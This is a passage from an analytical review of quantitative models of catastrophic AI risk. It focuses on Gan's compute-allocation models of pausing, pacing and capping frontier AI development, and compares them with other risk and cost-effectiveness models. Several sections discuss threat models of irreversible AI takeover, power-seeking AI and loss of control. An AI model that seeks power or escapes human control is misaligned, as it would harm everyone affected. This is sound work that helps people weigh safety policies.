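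Suppose a lab crosses a range of capability in 12 months. The state hazard is 0.01 a month, which adds up to 0.12, and the step hazard for the whole range is also 0.12. The cumulative hazard is 0.24, which means a 21 percent chance of catastrophe. If the lab takes 24 months instead, the state hazard adds up to 0.24 and the step hazard stays at 0.12. The total is then 0.36, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 30 percent.

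But if safety research halved both hazards over the whole 24 months, the total would be 0.18 and the chance of catastrophe 16 percent, lower than at the faster pace.

Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, make a related argument in a 2026 paper. According to Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), they show that faster technological development can lower cumulative risk when staying at the current level of technology is itself risky. Their model treats technology as a single quantity that can grow faster or slower, whereas the lab in Gan's model can also move compute from capability to safety and so learn more during a delay.

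The two models agree when safety research produces no knowledge. Gan proves that in this case, a lab that permanently cuts its share of capability research increases the total risk. The practical disagreement is therefore about how much people would learn during a delay.

### The judgments behind the numbers

The most important inputs come from *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. "Pacing" means controlling when developers may build AI above a given level of capability. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued for pacing in an essay a month later. In Gan's account, Amodei thinks slower progress could allow an extra year or two for alignment, testing and interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models).

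| Judgment | Value | What it determines in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the takeoff at full speed | 18 months | Speed of capability research |
| Chance of an irreversible AI takeover at full speed | 75% | Overall size of the hazards |
| The same chance under a government limit on risk | About 40% | Productivity of safety research |
| Time China would need to catch up if US development stopped | About a year | Longest acceptable delay |

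The AI Futures Project gave the first three numbers as an example and said it was highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. Other forecasters give much lower risks. Gan cites a forecast of a 25 percent chance of takeover by 2100, and survey medians of 5 to 10 percent, which Jones also cites.

The third judgment matters most for valuing a pause. The AI Futures Project was estimating the effect of a whole system of regulation, in which independent assessors judge each company's risk and the government caps that risk. Companies might respond by using safer but more expensive designs, or by withdrawing an AI system that misbehaves.

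Gan assumes that a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff would lower the risk by the same amount, with the usual 5 percent of compute going to safety and no growth in compute. He then finds the value of σ that makes this true:

0.018 + e^(−12σ) × 1.386 = 0.511

A cumulative hazard of 1.386 corresponds to a 75 percent risk, and 0.511 corresponds to 40 percent. The hazard during the pause itself is 0.018. The solution is σ = 0.086, so a month of safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard.

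The benefit of a pause is therefore an assumption of the model, based on a judgment about a different policy. Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in this way. He reports Amodei's view that today's AI models make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago, but this isn't a numerical estimate.

Even if σ were measured, it wouldn't provide the number missing from the Center for AI Safety's model, which is how much risk one researcher removes in a year of work. Gan's model measures safety effort as a share of a lab's compute and doesn't include researchers.

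### A risk ceiling with a deadline

Gan asks whether a government can promise both a risk ceiling and a deadline. Under the ceiling, the hazard never exceeds 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. Under the deadline, no level of capability arrives more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. The 12 months represent the lead over a foreign rival.

Without any safety knowledge, the state hazard of the final AI would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Safety research has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times to bring it under the ceiling. Even if the lab used all its compute for safety, each halving would take about 2.9 months, so the lab would need at least 17.2 months of research.

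This is longer than the 12-month delay, but the lab can also do safety research during the 18 months that development takes at full speed, which gives it 30 months in total. If research productivity is below 17.2/30, or 0.57, of the fitted value, no policy can keep both promises.

The fitted productivity isn't far above that limit. If the AI Futures Project had put the risk under regulation at 60 percent instead of 40, refitting Gan's equations would cut the estimated productivity of safety research by more than half. With the same ceiling, the lab would then need about 31.5 months of learning, and both promises would be impossible to keep.

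A lab also needs some compute for capability research, so a productivity of 0.57 may not be enough. Gan describes a policy that works at 0.69, which he calls learn-then-replay:

1. For 12 months the lab does only safety research.
2. It then follows the full-speed development path a year late. Its compute has quadrupled, so this takes 12.5 percent of its compute instead of 50.
3. All the remaining compute goes to safety research until the takeoff ends in month 30.

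This policy depends on safety methods from early systems still working on much stronger ones. If half of the knowledge became useless by the end of the takeoff, the policy would need productivity slightly above the fitted value. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan can neither find a policy that works nor rule one out.

Customers get no AI services during the 30 months. In a version that withholds less from them, learning lasts only 7.5 months. Capability research then gets 21 percent of compute, safety research 40 percent and customers 39 percent. This version keeps risk within the ceiling only if productivity is at least the fitted value.

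| Policy | Productivity | Risk at full speed | Risk under the policy | Loss of two-year services | Loss of five-year services |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months of learning | 0.69 | 88% | 8% | 100% | 13% |
| 12 months of learning | 1 | 75% | 2% | 100% | 13% |
| Cheaper version | 1 | 75% | 8% | 52% | 4.1% |

Gan compares the 8 percent in the first row with a full-speed risk of 75 percent, but the 75 percent assumes the higher, fitted productivity. His equations give about 88 percent at full speed if productivity is 0.69.

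The five-year losses look small because AI services grow so quickly. At full speed, the first five years of services are worth nearly 14 times as much as the first two, so most of the value comes after the delay ends. If the takeoff would take 36 months at full speed, the policy in the first row reduces five-year services by 43 percent instead of 13. Gan also doesn't discount future services for the chance that a catastrophe prevents them.

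Changing the full-speed risk to 25, 10 or 5 percent leaves the limits of 0.57 and 0.69 unchanged, but Gan also lowers the ceiling in proportion to the risk, to 0.0102 a month when the risk is 25 percent. He doesn't test a fixed ceiling against different levels of risk, so the result doesn't show whether the limits would stay the same in that case.

### Six ways to slow a lab

The AI Futures Project proposed four options. The simplest is a temporary pause in which all compute serves customers. Under the second, a government could set minimum shares of compute, for example 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for published safety research. The third would let companies automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The fourth is a limit on risk, such as 1 percent per company per month.

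Gan models versions of all four and adds two more, a pause that moves capability compute into safety research and a safety minimum that takes compute only from customers. He adjusts the rules so that none delays any level of capability by more than about a year. He also rescales the hazards so that full speed always carries a 75 percent risk. The table shows the change in risk in percentage points.

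| Rule | Fitted productivity | A quarter of it | No productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | −58.6 | −15.3 | +5.4 |
| Pause with extra safety research | −54.8 | −20.8 | −4.9 |
| Safety minimum paid for by customers | −29.1 | −7.4 | 0 |
| Pause with all compute serving customers | −12.3 | −6.4 | −3.6 |
| Risk ceiling | −10.5 | +24.5 | Development never finishes |
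| Only older models for AI research | −6.8 | +12.1 | +16.8 |

The ceiling does badly because the lab slows down only when the hazard reaches the limit, which leaves a risk of 64.5 percent at the fitted productivity. Learn-then-replay keeps the hazard under the same ceiling but leaves a risk of 2 percent, because the lab does most of its safety research before the dangerous stage. A regulator who sets only a ceiling could get either result.

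Total risk can also be high under a ceiling on the monthly hazard. If the hazard stayed at 0.0492 a month for all 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77 percent, slightly higher than at full speed. When safety research is less productive, the lab has to stay near the ceiling for longer, which adds to the total risk. Keeping the original ceiling would delay development by 25 months if safety research were half as productive as the fitted value, and by 52 months if it were a quarter as productive.

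Part of the increase in risk comes from the rescaling. If the hazards stay fixed while productivity is halved, the ceiling lowers the risk from 93.5 percent at full speed to 88.1 percent. But the delay is then almost 33 months, so the rival has overtaken the lab either way.

The AI Futures Project ranks the options differently. It considers a well-run limit on risk the best option, and thinks that reserving a fixed share of compute for safety gains most of the extra time too early. It would prefer to slow down late in the takeoff, when progress is most dangerous and more capable AI systems can help with alignment.

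The disagreement comes mainly from the assumption, in Gan's main scenario, that a month of safety research achieves as much early in the takeoff as late. If research productivity instead triples during the takeoff, the ceiling lowers the risk by 65 points, slightly more than the minimum shares do. The ceiling also does much better, lowering the risk by 52 points, if AI remains dangerous after the takeoff, because knowledge gained late then keeps protecting people. The ranking of the six rules therefore depends on these assumptions.

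Regulators would also find some of the rules harder to enforce. The AI Futures Project warns that companies would press the assessors to call their systems safe, and that a hostile government could use subjective assessments to punish a company. Auditors can more easily check what share of compute goes to safety research, but they can't easily tell safety research from capability research. The group suggests making companies publish nearly all the work that counts as safety research. A company that used its safety compute to improve its AI would then also help its competitors.

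### The best time to pause

A short pause lowers future hazard through learning but adds danger while the lab waits. Gan writes the net benefit of a month as

m × A − w

where m is the knowledge gained in the month, A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard of keeping the current AI. At the start of the takeoff this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 = 0.117, so pausing for a month lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 3 percentage points. The benefit shrinks as the takeoff proceeds and becomes negative after month 15.9. By then the current AI is dangerous to keep, and less danger lies ahead for new knowledge to reduce.

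Nick Bostrom weighs the same two effects in a 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which according to its subtitle covers considerations for people who already exist. According to Gan, a later pause can be worth more in one of Bostrom's models because stronger AI systems make safety research more productive.

Gan tests this with a 12-month pause in which the lab moves its capability compute into safety research. Starting at once lowers the risk from 75 to 15 percent. No later start does better, even if research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff. If half of the early knowledge also becomes useless by the end, the best start moves to month 9.2, which leaves a risk of 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for pausing at once. Bostrom's point can therefore change the best start date, but in this example moving to that date lowers the risk much less than pausing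 at all does.

A government that waits for the best date to pause may also exceed its risk ceiling before then. At full speed, the monthly hazard passes 0.0492 after about 13 months, and later research cannot undo that.

Pausing early helps a little in Gan's model even if nobody learns anything. The lab's compute keeps growing during the pause, so the lab later moves through the dangerous levels of capability faster and spends less time at each. A 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points for this reason alone, while one that starts after month 12.8 raises it. Part of the benefit of an early pause comes from going faster later, which is the effect that Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe.

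The result assumes that doubling the speed of progress only doubles the step hazard per month. If very fast progress is disproportionately dangerous, catching up after a pause could increase the risk. The AI Futures Project has a similar worry that an international agreement could leave companies with a large stock of unused compute and lead to a very fast takeoff when it ends.

### Taking the compute from customers

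A government can also increase safety research without slowing development by moving compute to it from customers. Gan looks for the best way to do this when customers may lose at most 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the takeoff. If the shares stay constant, safety research gets 14.8 percent of compute instead of 5 percent, and customers get 35.2 percent instead of 45 percent. Doing more of the research early is better because the knowledge protects more of the takeoff, and customers lose less because services are worth less then.

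With the best timing, the policy lowers a full-speed risk of 75 percent to 51 percent, and one of 25 percent to 14 percent. It doesn't delay any level of capability, so it gives a foreign rival no advantage.

This measure reduces five-year services by about 0.37 percent, far less than learn-then-replay does. The version of learn-then-replay with the smaller loss lowers the risk from 75 to 8 percent but reduces services by 4.1 percent, about four times as much for each percentage point of risk reduction. But a government that stopped at the first measure would still face a risk of about one in two.

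Adding cuts to capability research improves the result by less than one point at this budget. Whether such cuts are worthwhile depends on how much of the lab's research compute customers could use after the takeoff ends, because a delay makes them wait for that compute as well as for better models. If customers could use all of it, Gan finds that taking compute from customers removes 0.084 of cumulative hazard per unit of lost services, while taking it from capability research removes 0.062. If customers could use none of it, taking compute from capability research removes 0.111 and becomes the better choice.

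The answer changes when customers would receive 63.5 percent of compute after the takeoff. It also depends on how compute is divided before the takeoff ends, which Gan assumed. If capability research uses more than about 64 percent of compute, cutting it is cheaper even when customers can use all the compute this frees. One AI company's 2026 accounts show that at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, so the assumed 50 percent may be too low.

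### Rival labs and rival countries

The models described so far assume a single lab that follows whatever rule the government sets. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that compete for commercial leadership. Each gains from arriving first but bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. When the labs race, they finish the takeoff in 18 months. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the risk would fall from 75 percent to about 4 percent.

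Gan chose the strength of competition so that the labs would race at the 18-month pace, which makes that figure an input. The 69 months is a result of the model, but it would be hard to achieve within one country. It implies a delay of 51 months, more than four times as long as the AI Futures Project thinks the United States could delay before China caught up.

A lab that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals only partly match its slowdown. Requiring every lab to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety, without limiting speed, lowers the risk only to 53.6 percent. Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so he expects the race to continue as fast as before.

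*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause agreed between two countries. The follower starts six months behind the leader but would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped, because it could no longer copy new advances. Either country might secretly resume development, so each needs enough time to detect the other's restart and respond.

The time a secret project would need to reach the frozen frontier shrinks during the pause, because both countries' compute keeps growing. After 24 months of pause, the follower could catch up in 5.7 months instead of 12. Shorter warning requires more monitoring, and in Gan's example the monitoring becomes too expensive to justify the agreement after 18.9 months. If both countries also commit to matching amounts of verified safety research, the agreement lasts 25.5 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months, and doubling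 the cost makes it unworkable from the start. These estimates of how long the agreement lasts depend on values Gan assumed for what each country gains from cooperating or cheating.

In Gan's example, if the follower keeps racing, a risk ceiling or a limit to older research models lowers the chance of a catastrophe in the leading country but raises the chance of one somewhere in the world. This is because both rules delay the leader late in the takeoff, when the follower can catch up at a dangerous stage. An agreement avoids this only while it lasts, and the AI Futures Project's plan for one includes a five-year pause. In the example, neither cheaper monitoring nor matching safety research would be enough on its own to support a pause that long.

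## How the models differ and what limits comparisons of safety investments

The nine models and families of models differ in what they measure as well as in how they calculate it.

| Model | Outcome | Structure | Source of inputs | Treatment of uncertainty | How an intervention enters | Unit of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett and Baum | Major global catastrophe caused by a superintelligence | Fault tree and influence diagram | None in 2016; the modellers' judgments in 2017 | Undecided gates; weighted opinions | Arrows from five decisions to events | Probability |
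| Carlsmith | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | Chain of six premises | His own judgment, later that of reviewers and superforecasters | Low and high values; spread of reviewers' answers | An analyst changes the premises | Probability |
| MTAIR | Existential catastrophe from AI | Map of disputed questions; calculator with Carlsmith's premises | Carlsmith, his reviewers and users | Monte Carlo simulation; weight on outside views | A user changes the premises | Distribution of probabilities |
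| SaferAI | Damage from nine kinds of cyberattack | Attackers × attempts × success × damage | Crime data, experts and a language model | Monte Carlo simulation | Changed factors; a suggested factor for access | Dollars a year |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | Direct conditional forecasts | Experts and superforecasters | Spread of forecasts | A second forecast that assumes safeguards | Probability per year |
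| Rethink Priorities | Extinction and other disasters | Simulation of projects and of the future | Staff defaults or users | Monte Carlo simulation; attitudes to risk | Assumed chance and size of success or backfire | DALYs averted per $1,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | Amount of safety research | Model of careers | Estimates from program staff | Varied inputs | Careers with and without a program | Research years (QARYs) per $1 million |
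| Jones | Human extinction | Economic optimisation | Official values of life; assumed ranges | Monte Carlo simulation | Spending with an assumed effectiveness | Share of GDP |
| Gan | Irreversible loss of control over AI | Hazard rates that depend on compute | Judgments of the AI Futures Project | Different assumptions about safety research | A rule for dividing compute | Probability; share of AI services lost |

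The results also cover different periods. Carlsmith's estimate runs to 2070, the epidemic forecasts are for a single year, and Rethink Priorities' default settings count 1,000 years of benefits. Only the Forecasting Research Institute and Gan estimate a risk with and without a specific policy. The other models of risk require a separate estimate of the policy's effect.

### A pause and a safeguard

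Two interventions show how much this matters. One is a one-year pause in capability research, with the freed compute going to safety research. The other is a safeguard on deployed models, such as a filter that stops users from getting help with attacks.

| Model | Pause with added safety research | Safeguard on deployed models |
|---|---|---|
| Barrett and Baum | Research only, without dates or numbers | Confinement, without numbers |
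| Carlsmith and MTAIR | Probability, if an analyst changes the premises | The same, but only for systems that seek power |
| SaferAI | Dollars a year, for the delay alone | Dollars a year, with a factor for access |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Only with new forecasts | Probability of an epidemic |
| Rethink Priorities | DALYs per $1,000, with an assumed effect | DALYs per $1,000, with an assumed effect |
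| Center for AI Safety | QARYs for the research, nothing for the delay | Only the research behind it |
| Jones | Share of GDP, with an assumed effectiveness | Share of GDP, with an assumed effectiveness |
| Gan | Probability of losing control, and lost services | Probability, with an assumed cut in the hazard |

Gan's model suits the pause best. In his main scenario, the pause lowers the chance of losing control over AI by 54.8 percentage points. Across ten versions of his assumptions about safety research, the reduction ranges from 20.8 to 67.8 points.

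In Carlsmith's argument, a year's delay by itself reduces risk only slightly. If it lowered the chance that APS systems become possible by 2070 from 65 to 64 percent, total risk would fall by 0.08 percentage points. Any larger benefit has to come from the alignment premise, and the analyst has to decide how much the added research would lower that premise's probability.

SaferAI's models can represent the delay but not the research. In the invented ransomware example, AI raises yearly damage to $370 million. If another year of AI progress would raise it to $450 million, a pause would prevent $80 million in damage that year.

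The epidemic forecasts are best suited to valuing the safeguard, although they combine protections on AI models with screening of DNA orders. If AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, the median forecasts with and without these combined measures differ by 0.85 percentage points a year. SaferAI's models could give the safeguard's benefit in dollars once someone estimates how many attackers would get past the filter. Carlsmith's premises don't cover the safeguard because they concern AI systems that seek power, not people who misuse AI.

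Gan doesn't model safeguards either, but a user could enter one as a cut in state hazard, the monthly danger of having a system in use. Gan's companion paper on dividing compute includes misuse in this danger. State hazard makes up half of the total hazard at full speed, so if the user assumed that a safeguard halved it throughout the takeoff, the risk would fall from 75 to 65 percent.

A funder who takes each intervention's estimate from the model best suited to that intervention has to compare 55 points of one risk with 0.85 points a year of another.

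### Effects that nobody has measured

Most of the effect sizes are assumptions. Even the epidemic forecasters, who answered a question about particular safeguards, could give only their judgment.

Tests could fill part of the gap. A developer could measure how often hired testers get past a filter, which would help estimate the access factor in SaferAI's models. But criminals may be more or less persistent than the testers.

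Uncertainty about effects can change how the options rank as well as how much each one changes the risk. Gan also compares his six rules for slowing a lab under the ten versions of safety research. If safety research achieves more as the amount of compute grows, a risk ceiling lowers the risk by 74 points, the largest reduction for any rule in any version. If each unit of safety compute also advances capability as much as a fifth of a unit of capability compute, the same ceiling raises the risk by 24 points.

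Minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research are a more reliable choice. They rank first in six of the ten versions and second in the other four. This consistent ranking is more useful to a regulator than any single estimate of risk reduction. But the ten versions share most of their equations and start from the same 75 percent risk, so they are less independent than ten separate studies. None of them covers the case where safety research achieves nothing, and in that case the minimum shares raise the risk.

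### Converting one unit into another

If an alignment programme lowered existential risk by 1 basis point a year and cost the same as the biological safeguards, a funder comparing them would need to know how often an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people would become an existential catastrophe. The epidemic study doesn't provide this number. The safeguards' 0.85-percentage-point reduction in epidemic risk would lower existential risk by 0.085 basis points a year if the answer is one time in 1,000, making the alignment programme better, but by 8.5 basis points if it is one time in ten, making the safeguards better.

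The funder could count expected deaths instead. If such an epidemic kills 1 million people on average, the safeguards prevent 8,500 expected deaths a year. But an average that low assumes that such epidemics almost never cause extinction. If even one in 1,000 killed everyone, those deaths alone would raise the average above 8 million. The average therefore depends mostly on the rarest and worst cases, which are also the hardest to estimate.

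Gan reports risk and lost AI services separately and doesn't convert one into the other. The value of a statistical life can't be used to convert them, because it comes from choices about small risks and can't be scaled up to large ones. At $10 million per life, a 54.8-percentage-point cut in a person's risk of death would be worth about $5.5 million, which is more than 60 years of US GDP per person and more than most people could pay.

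Results in the same unit can also be hard to compare when they assume different reductions in risk. Growiec and Prettner's planner would give up at least 10 percent of consumption a year for complete safety, even at very low estimates of the risk. In Jones's model, spending reduces the risk only partially, and the baseline result is 15.8 percent of GDP, or nothing once the model includes every year's cost.

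### The optimizer's curse

A funder who compares many programmes and picks the one with the highest estimate will usually be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased, because that programme is likely to be both good and overestimated. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006).

Suppose ten programmes cost $27 million each. Their true effects average a risk reduction of 2 basis points, with a standard deviation of 1, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2. If a funder picks the programme with the highest estimate, that estimate will be about 5.4 basis points on average, but the programme will reduce risk by only about 2.7. The funder expects to pay about $5 million per basis point but actually pays about $10 million.

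The correction is to move each estimate towards a prior, meaning what the funder would have expected before seeing the estimate:

corrected estimate = prior mean + k × (estimate − prior mean)

k = variance of true effects / (variance of true effects + variance of errors)

In the example, k = 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2, so the winning estimate becomes 2 + 0.2 × (5.4 − 2), or about 2.7 basis points.

If all the estimates are equally noisy, the correction lowers the funder's expectations without changing the order of the programmes, but it can change the order if some are noisier than others. Suppose a research programme has an estimate of 6 basis points with the same error as before, while a safeguard has an estimate of 4 with an error of only 0.5, which makes its k 0.8. The research programme's estimate shrinks to 2.8 and the safeguard's to 3.6, so the safeguard should come first. The correction therefore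 favours interventions that people can test, which is reasonable as long as the prior is also fair to those they can't.

Estimates of AI safety work can differ by orders of magnitude, so applying the correction to their logarithms often makes more sense. Clatterbuck's range for effective projects was 0.1 to 10 basis points per $1 billion. Suppose 95 percent of projects lie in that range, centred on 1, and a typical estimate is wrong by a factor of ten. The correction then reduces an estimate of 30 basis points per $1 billion to an expected benefit of about 3.4.

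The hardest step is choosing the prior. Clatterbuck's range reflects what researchers in the field typically think, so it may contain the same optimism as the estimates it is supposed to correct. Shrinking also can't remove an error that all the estimates share. If every alignment programme's estimate starts from a baseline risk that is five times too high, the programmes may still be ranked correctly against each other, but all of them will look too good compared with work on pandemics. A funder who chooses among models instead of programmes has the same problem, because the model that makes a favoured project look best probably overestimates it.

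### What the next unit of effort adds

A funder with more money to give needs to know what the extra money would add (its marginal return), but evaluations often measure the average return on money already spent.

In Gan's equation for safety research, extra compute adds much less than the same amount already in use. A lab that puts 5 percent of its compute into safety research learns at a rate set to 1. With no compute for safety, the rate would be 0.5, because Gan assumes that the lab still learns from studying its deployed systems. With 10 percent, it would be 1.21. The existing 5 percent therefore adds 0.5, and another 5 percent would add 0.21. A regulator who expected both to add the same amount would overestimate the benefit of the new compute by more than a factor of two.

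An average taken from a very large programme, by contrast, understates the effect of a small increase in safety research. The pause moves 50 percent of compute into safety research and raises the learning rate by 1.16. That averages about 0.12 for every 5 percent of compute, a little more than half of what the next 5 percent would add.

The best source of compute for an intervention can also change with the intervention's size. In Gan's companion paper, extra safety compute can come from customers or from capability research. If customers can lose at most 11.5 percent of their services, which source sacrifices less value depends on how much compute they would receive after the takeoff. If they can lose three times as much, taking additional compute from capability research sacrifices less value at the margin, however much compute customers would receive later, because customers who have already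 given up a lot of compute value what remains more highly.

### Why separate benefits don't add up

Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that developers build a misaligned system and a 40 percent chance that people then fail to contain it. The risk is 20 percent, and halving either probability lowers the risk by 10 percentage points. But once alignment research has halved the first probability, halving the second lowers the risk by only 5 more points. If two organisations each claimed credit for 10 points, their claims would add up to the whole risk, although a 5 percent risk would remain.

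When catastrophe can occur through separate pathways, progress on one makes work on the other more valuable. Suppose misuse has a 50 percent probability of causing a catastrophe and misalignment has an independent probability of 40 percent. The total risk is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6, or 70 percent. Closing the misalignment pathway reduces the total risk by 20 percentage points if the misuse pathway is still open, and by 40 points if it is already closed. The difference is small if both pathways are unlikely. With probabilities of 5 percent each, closing one reduces the risk by 4.75 points if the other is open and by 5 points if the other is closed.

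No single number therefore describes how much risk an intervention removes. One convention, the Shapley value, averages an intervention's benefit over every order in which people could carry out the interventions. In the example with two pathways, closing the misuse pathway gets credit for 40 points and closing the misalignment pathway for 30, and these credits add up to the total risk of 70 points. This is a fair way to divide credit for past work, but a funder deciding what to do next needs to know what others have already done or will do.

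The value of a pause also depends on how much compute safety research gets. In Gan's main scenario, the first month of a pause at the start of the takeoff lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 1.4 percentage points if all compute serves customers, and by about 6.4 points if safety research gets the compute from capability research. Later in the takeoff, a short pause stops being worthwhile in month 14.8 in the first case and in month 16.7 in the second. A funder of safety research and a regulator considering a pause therefore each affect the value of the other's work.

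The safest approach is to evaluate whole portfolios, but ten programmes can form 1,023 portfolios. A simpler method is to choose the best programme, recalculate the value of the others, and repeat. This works fairly well when interventions reduce each other's value. But it can miss a pair that achieves a lot together and almost nothing separately, such as better alignment methods and a rule that makes companies use them.

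### Disagreement about structure

In a 2026 workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues drew on discussion among 22 experts on AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. They report no consensus on which model structures, such as fault trees, event trees or Bayesian networks, suit which AI risks. If two groups model the same danger with different structures, their results are hard to compare.

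*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) points out that economic models such as Jones's build in the assumption that a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, and studies what incentives it would have to help them instead. If Jones's 1 percent risk were the chance of a misaligned superintelligence, and only half of such systems would cause extinction, the extinction risk would fall to 0.5 percent and the best share of GDP to spend on safety in his original calculation would fall by nearly half.

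Correlations between parameters are another source of disagreement. A model with n parameters has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that could be correlated, so Carlsmith's six premises have 15 and the ten factors that SaferAI's experts estimated for ransomware have 45. Jackson and colleagues warn that adding a number for each correlation may introduce more uncertainty than the extra realism is worth, and they treat this as a reason to keep models small.

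Workshop participants also doubted that more detailed models are better when data are poor, because the results can become very sensitive to weak assumptions. The coarse bands that Wisakanto and colleagues use avoid false precision, but they can hide the benefit of an intervention. If one band runs from 1 to 10 percent, a programme that lowers the risk from 5 to 2 percent does not change the band.

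Most current models also describe a single moment, with a typical attack and a fixed defence. Jackson and colleagues note that attackers and defenders adapt to each other, sometimes within one attack. A model that included these responses would need many more parameters. The alternative is to rebuild simple models often, but participants worried that the field lacks the resources to do this.

Jackson and colleagues see some advantage in having several models. Two models could give very different totals but rank two interventions in the same order, and for many decisions the ranking matters more than the totals. Where the models' results differ, comparing them shows which assumptions matter.

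This works only if the models are reasonably independent. MTAIR's calculator uses Carlsmith's premises, so the two aren't separate pieces of evidence. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo gave two of the highest estimates among Carlsmith's reviewers. They also co-wrote the AI Futures Project's 2026 takeoff forecasts, and Gan takes his main inputs from that group. Nobody can yet weight models of AI catastrophe by how well they have predicted, as weather forecasters can with theirs, so the weights would be another judgment.

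### Pathways that the models leave out

Touzet and colleagues observe that published scenarios tend to focus on one kind of risk and rarely follow it all the way from its source to the harm. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, examines six kinds:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- sudden loss of control
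- gradual loss of control
- environmental risk
- geopolitical risk

According to Chin, leading developers typically base their capability assessments on weapons, cyberattacks and sudden loss of control. The nine models have a similar bias. MTAIR's map includes gradual loss of control, but none of the nine sets out the steps to an environmental or geopolitical catastrophe. The Jones and Rethink Priorities models could include such dangers in their total risk, but wouldn't show which intervention would prevent them.

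Some pathways are hard to write as a chain of events. Chin describes how a small disruption in a tightly connected supply chain could set off feedback loops and a much larger collapse. Harm can also come from people's reaction to an earlier effect, for example if mass unemployment from automation leads to political breakdown. Wisakanto and colleagues add that an AI system may fail in ways its assessors never included in their diagrams.

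Jackson and colleagues suggest that such gaps make many current methods' estimates a lower bound on the risk. They consider a lower bound less suitable for showing that a system is safe but still useful for comparing interventions. However, the gaps can also distort these comparisons. In the example with two pathways, leaving out misuse lowers the estimated total risk from 70 percent to 40 percent. It also raises the estimated benefit of closing the misalignment pathway from 20 percentage points to 40, and reduces the estimated benefit of preventing misuse to zero.

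### Checking a model against the world

Nobody can check a model of AI catastrophe against past cases, as insurers check flood models against records of floods, and years without a catastrophe provide little evidence about which model is right. Suppose one model puts the risk at 0.2 percent a year and another at 2 percent. Ten years without a catastrophe have a probability of 98 percent under the lower estimate and 82 percent under the higher one, so they would shift the odds towards the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.2.

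Smaller harms are easier to observe, but Jackson and colleagues describe problems with records of these harms too. Reports of the damage from the same kind of attack vary widely, and databases of software flaws usually don't record whether AI helped to find them. As attackers begin to use AI routinely, researchers will also lose the ability to compare attacks made with and without it. Using language models to estimate the missing numbers risks circularity, because the estimates would come from the same kind of system whose risk is being assessed.

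Researchers can still check parts of a model. The laboratory trial with novices tested one step toward an AI-enabled epidemic, and many forecasters lowered their estimates after seeing the result. Jackson and colleagues recommend running more such trials and comparing the results with the corresponding model parameters. Analysts can also change each input to see how much the result changes, and check whether the same inputs matter most when different experts supply the numbers. These last two checks show whether a model's results are stable, which doesn't establish that they are correct.

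Models also go out of date. Workshop participants proposed recording the evidence for every assumption and the level of confidence in it, so that people can see which assumptions a new finding undermines. They generally wanted models to be updated when important new evidence appears, such as a much more capable AI system or a new kind of attack, and not only on fixed dates.

### Reasons to use the models anyway

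Funders and regulators have to choose between interventions whether or not they use a model. If they rely on intuition, they still make assumptions about effect sizes and missing pathways, but other people can't inspect those assumptions. Jackson and colleagues think building a model is useful even before anyone adds numbers, because it reveals assumptions, gaps in the evidence and steps that an attacker would find hard to complete. Touzet and colleagues cite evidence that risk modelling has reduced risks in finance and insurance. Those industries have far more data on losses, so the benefit may be smaller for AI.

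An inaccurate model can still separate very good options from very poor ones. Suppose the estimates of two programmes' cost-effectiveness are each typically wrong by a factor of ten, and the errors are independent. A programme that is truly 1,000 times as cost-effective as the other will have the higher estimate about 98 percent of the time, but this falls to about 58 percent if it is only twice as cost-effective. A funder could therefore use such estimates to reject the worst options and choose among the rest on other grounds, such as how much it would learn from funding each one.

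Models can also show which uncertain inputs would change a decision. Evidence about how well people recover from large AI failures would do more to narrow the gap between Carlsmith's and the superforecasters' risk estimates than better forecasts of when APS systems will arrive. In Gan's model, a regulator who wants to promise both a risk ceiling and a deadline should first measure the productivity of safety research.

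A rough estimate is sometimes enough to choose between interventions. The biological safeguards and the alignment programme are equally good if one epidemic in 85 would become an existential catastrophe. A funder may not know whether the true share is one in 1,000 or one in a million, but either answer favours the alignment programme.
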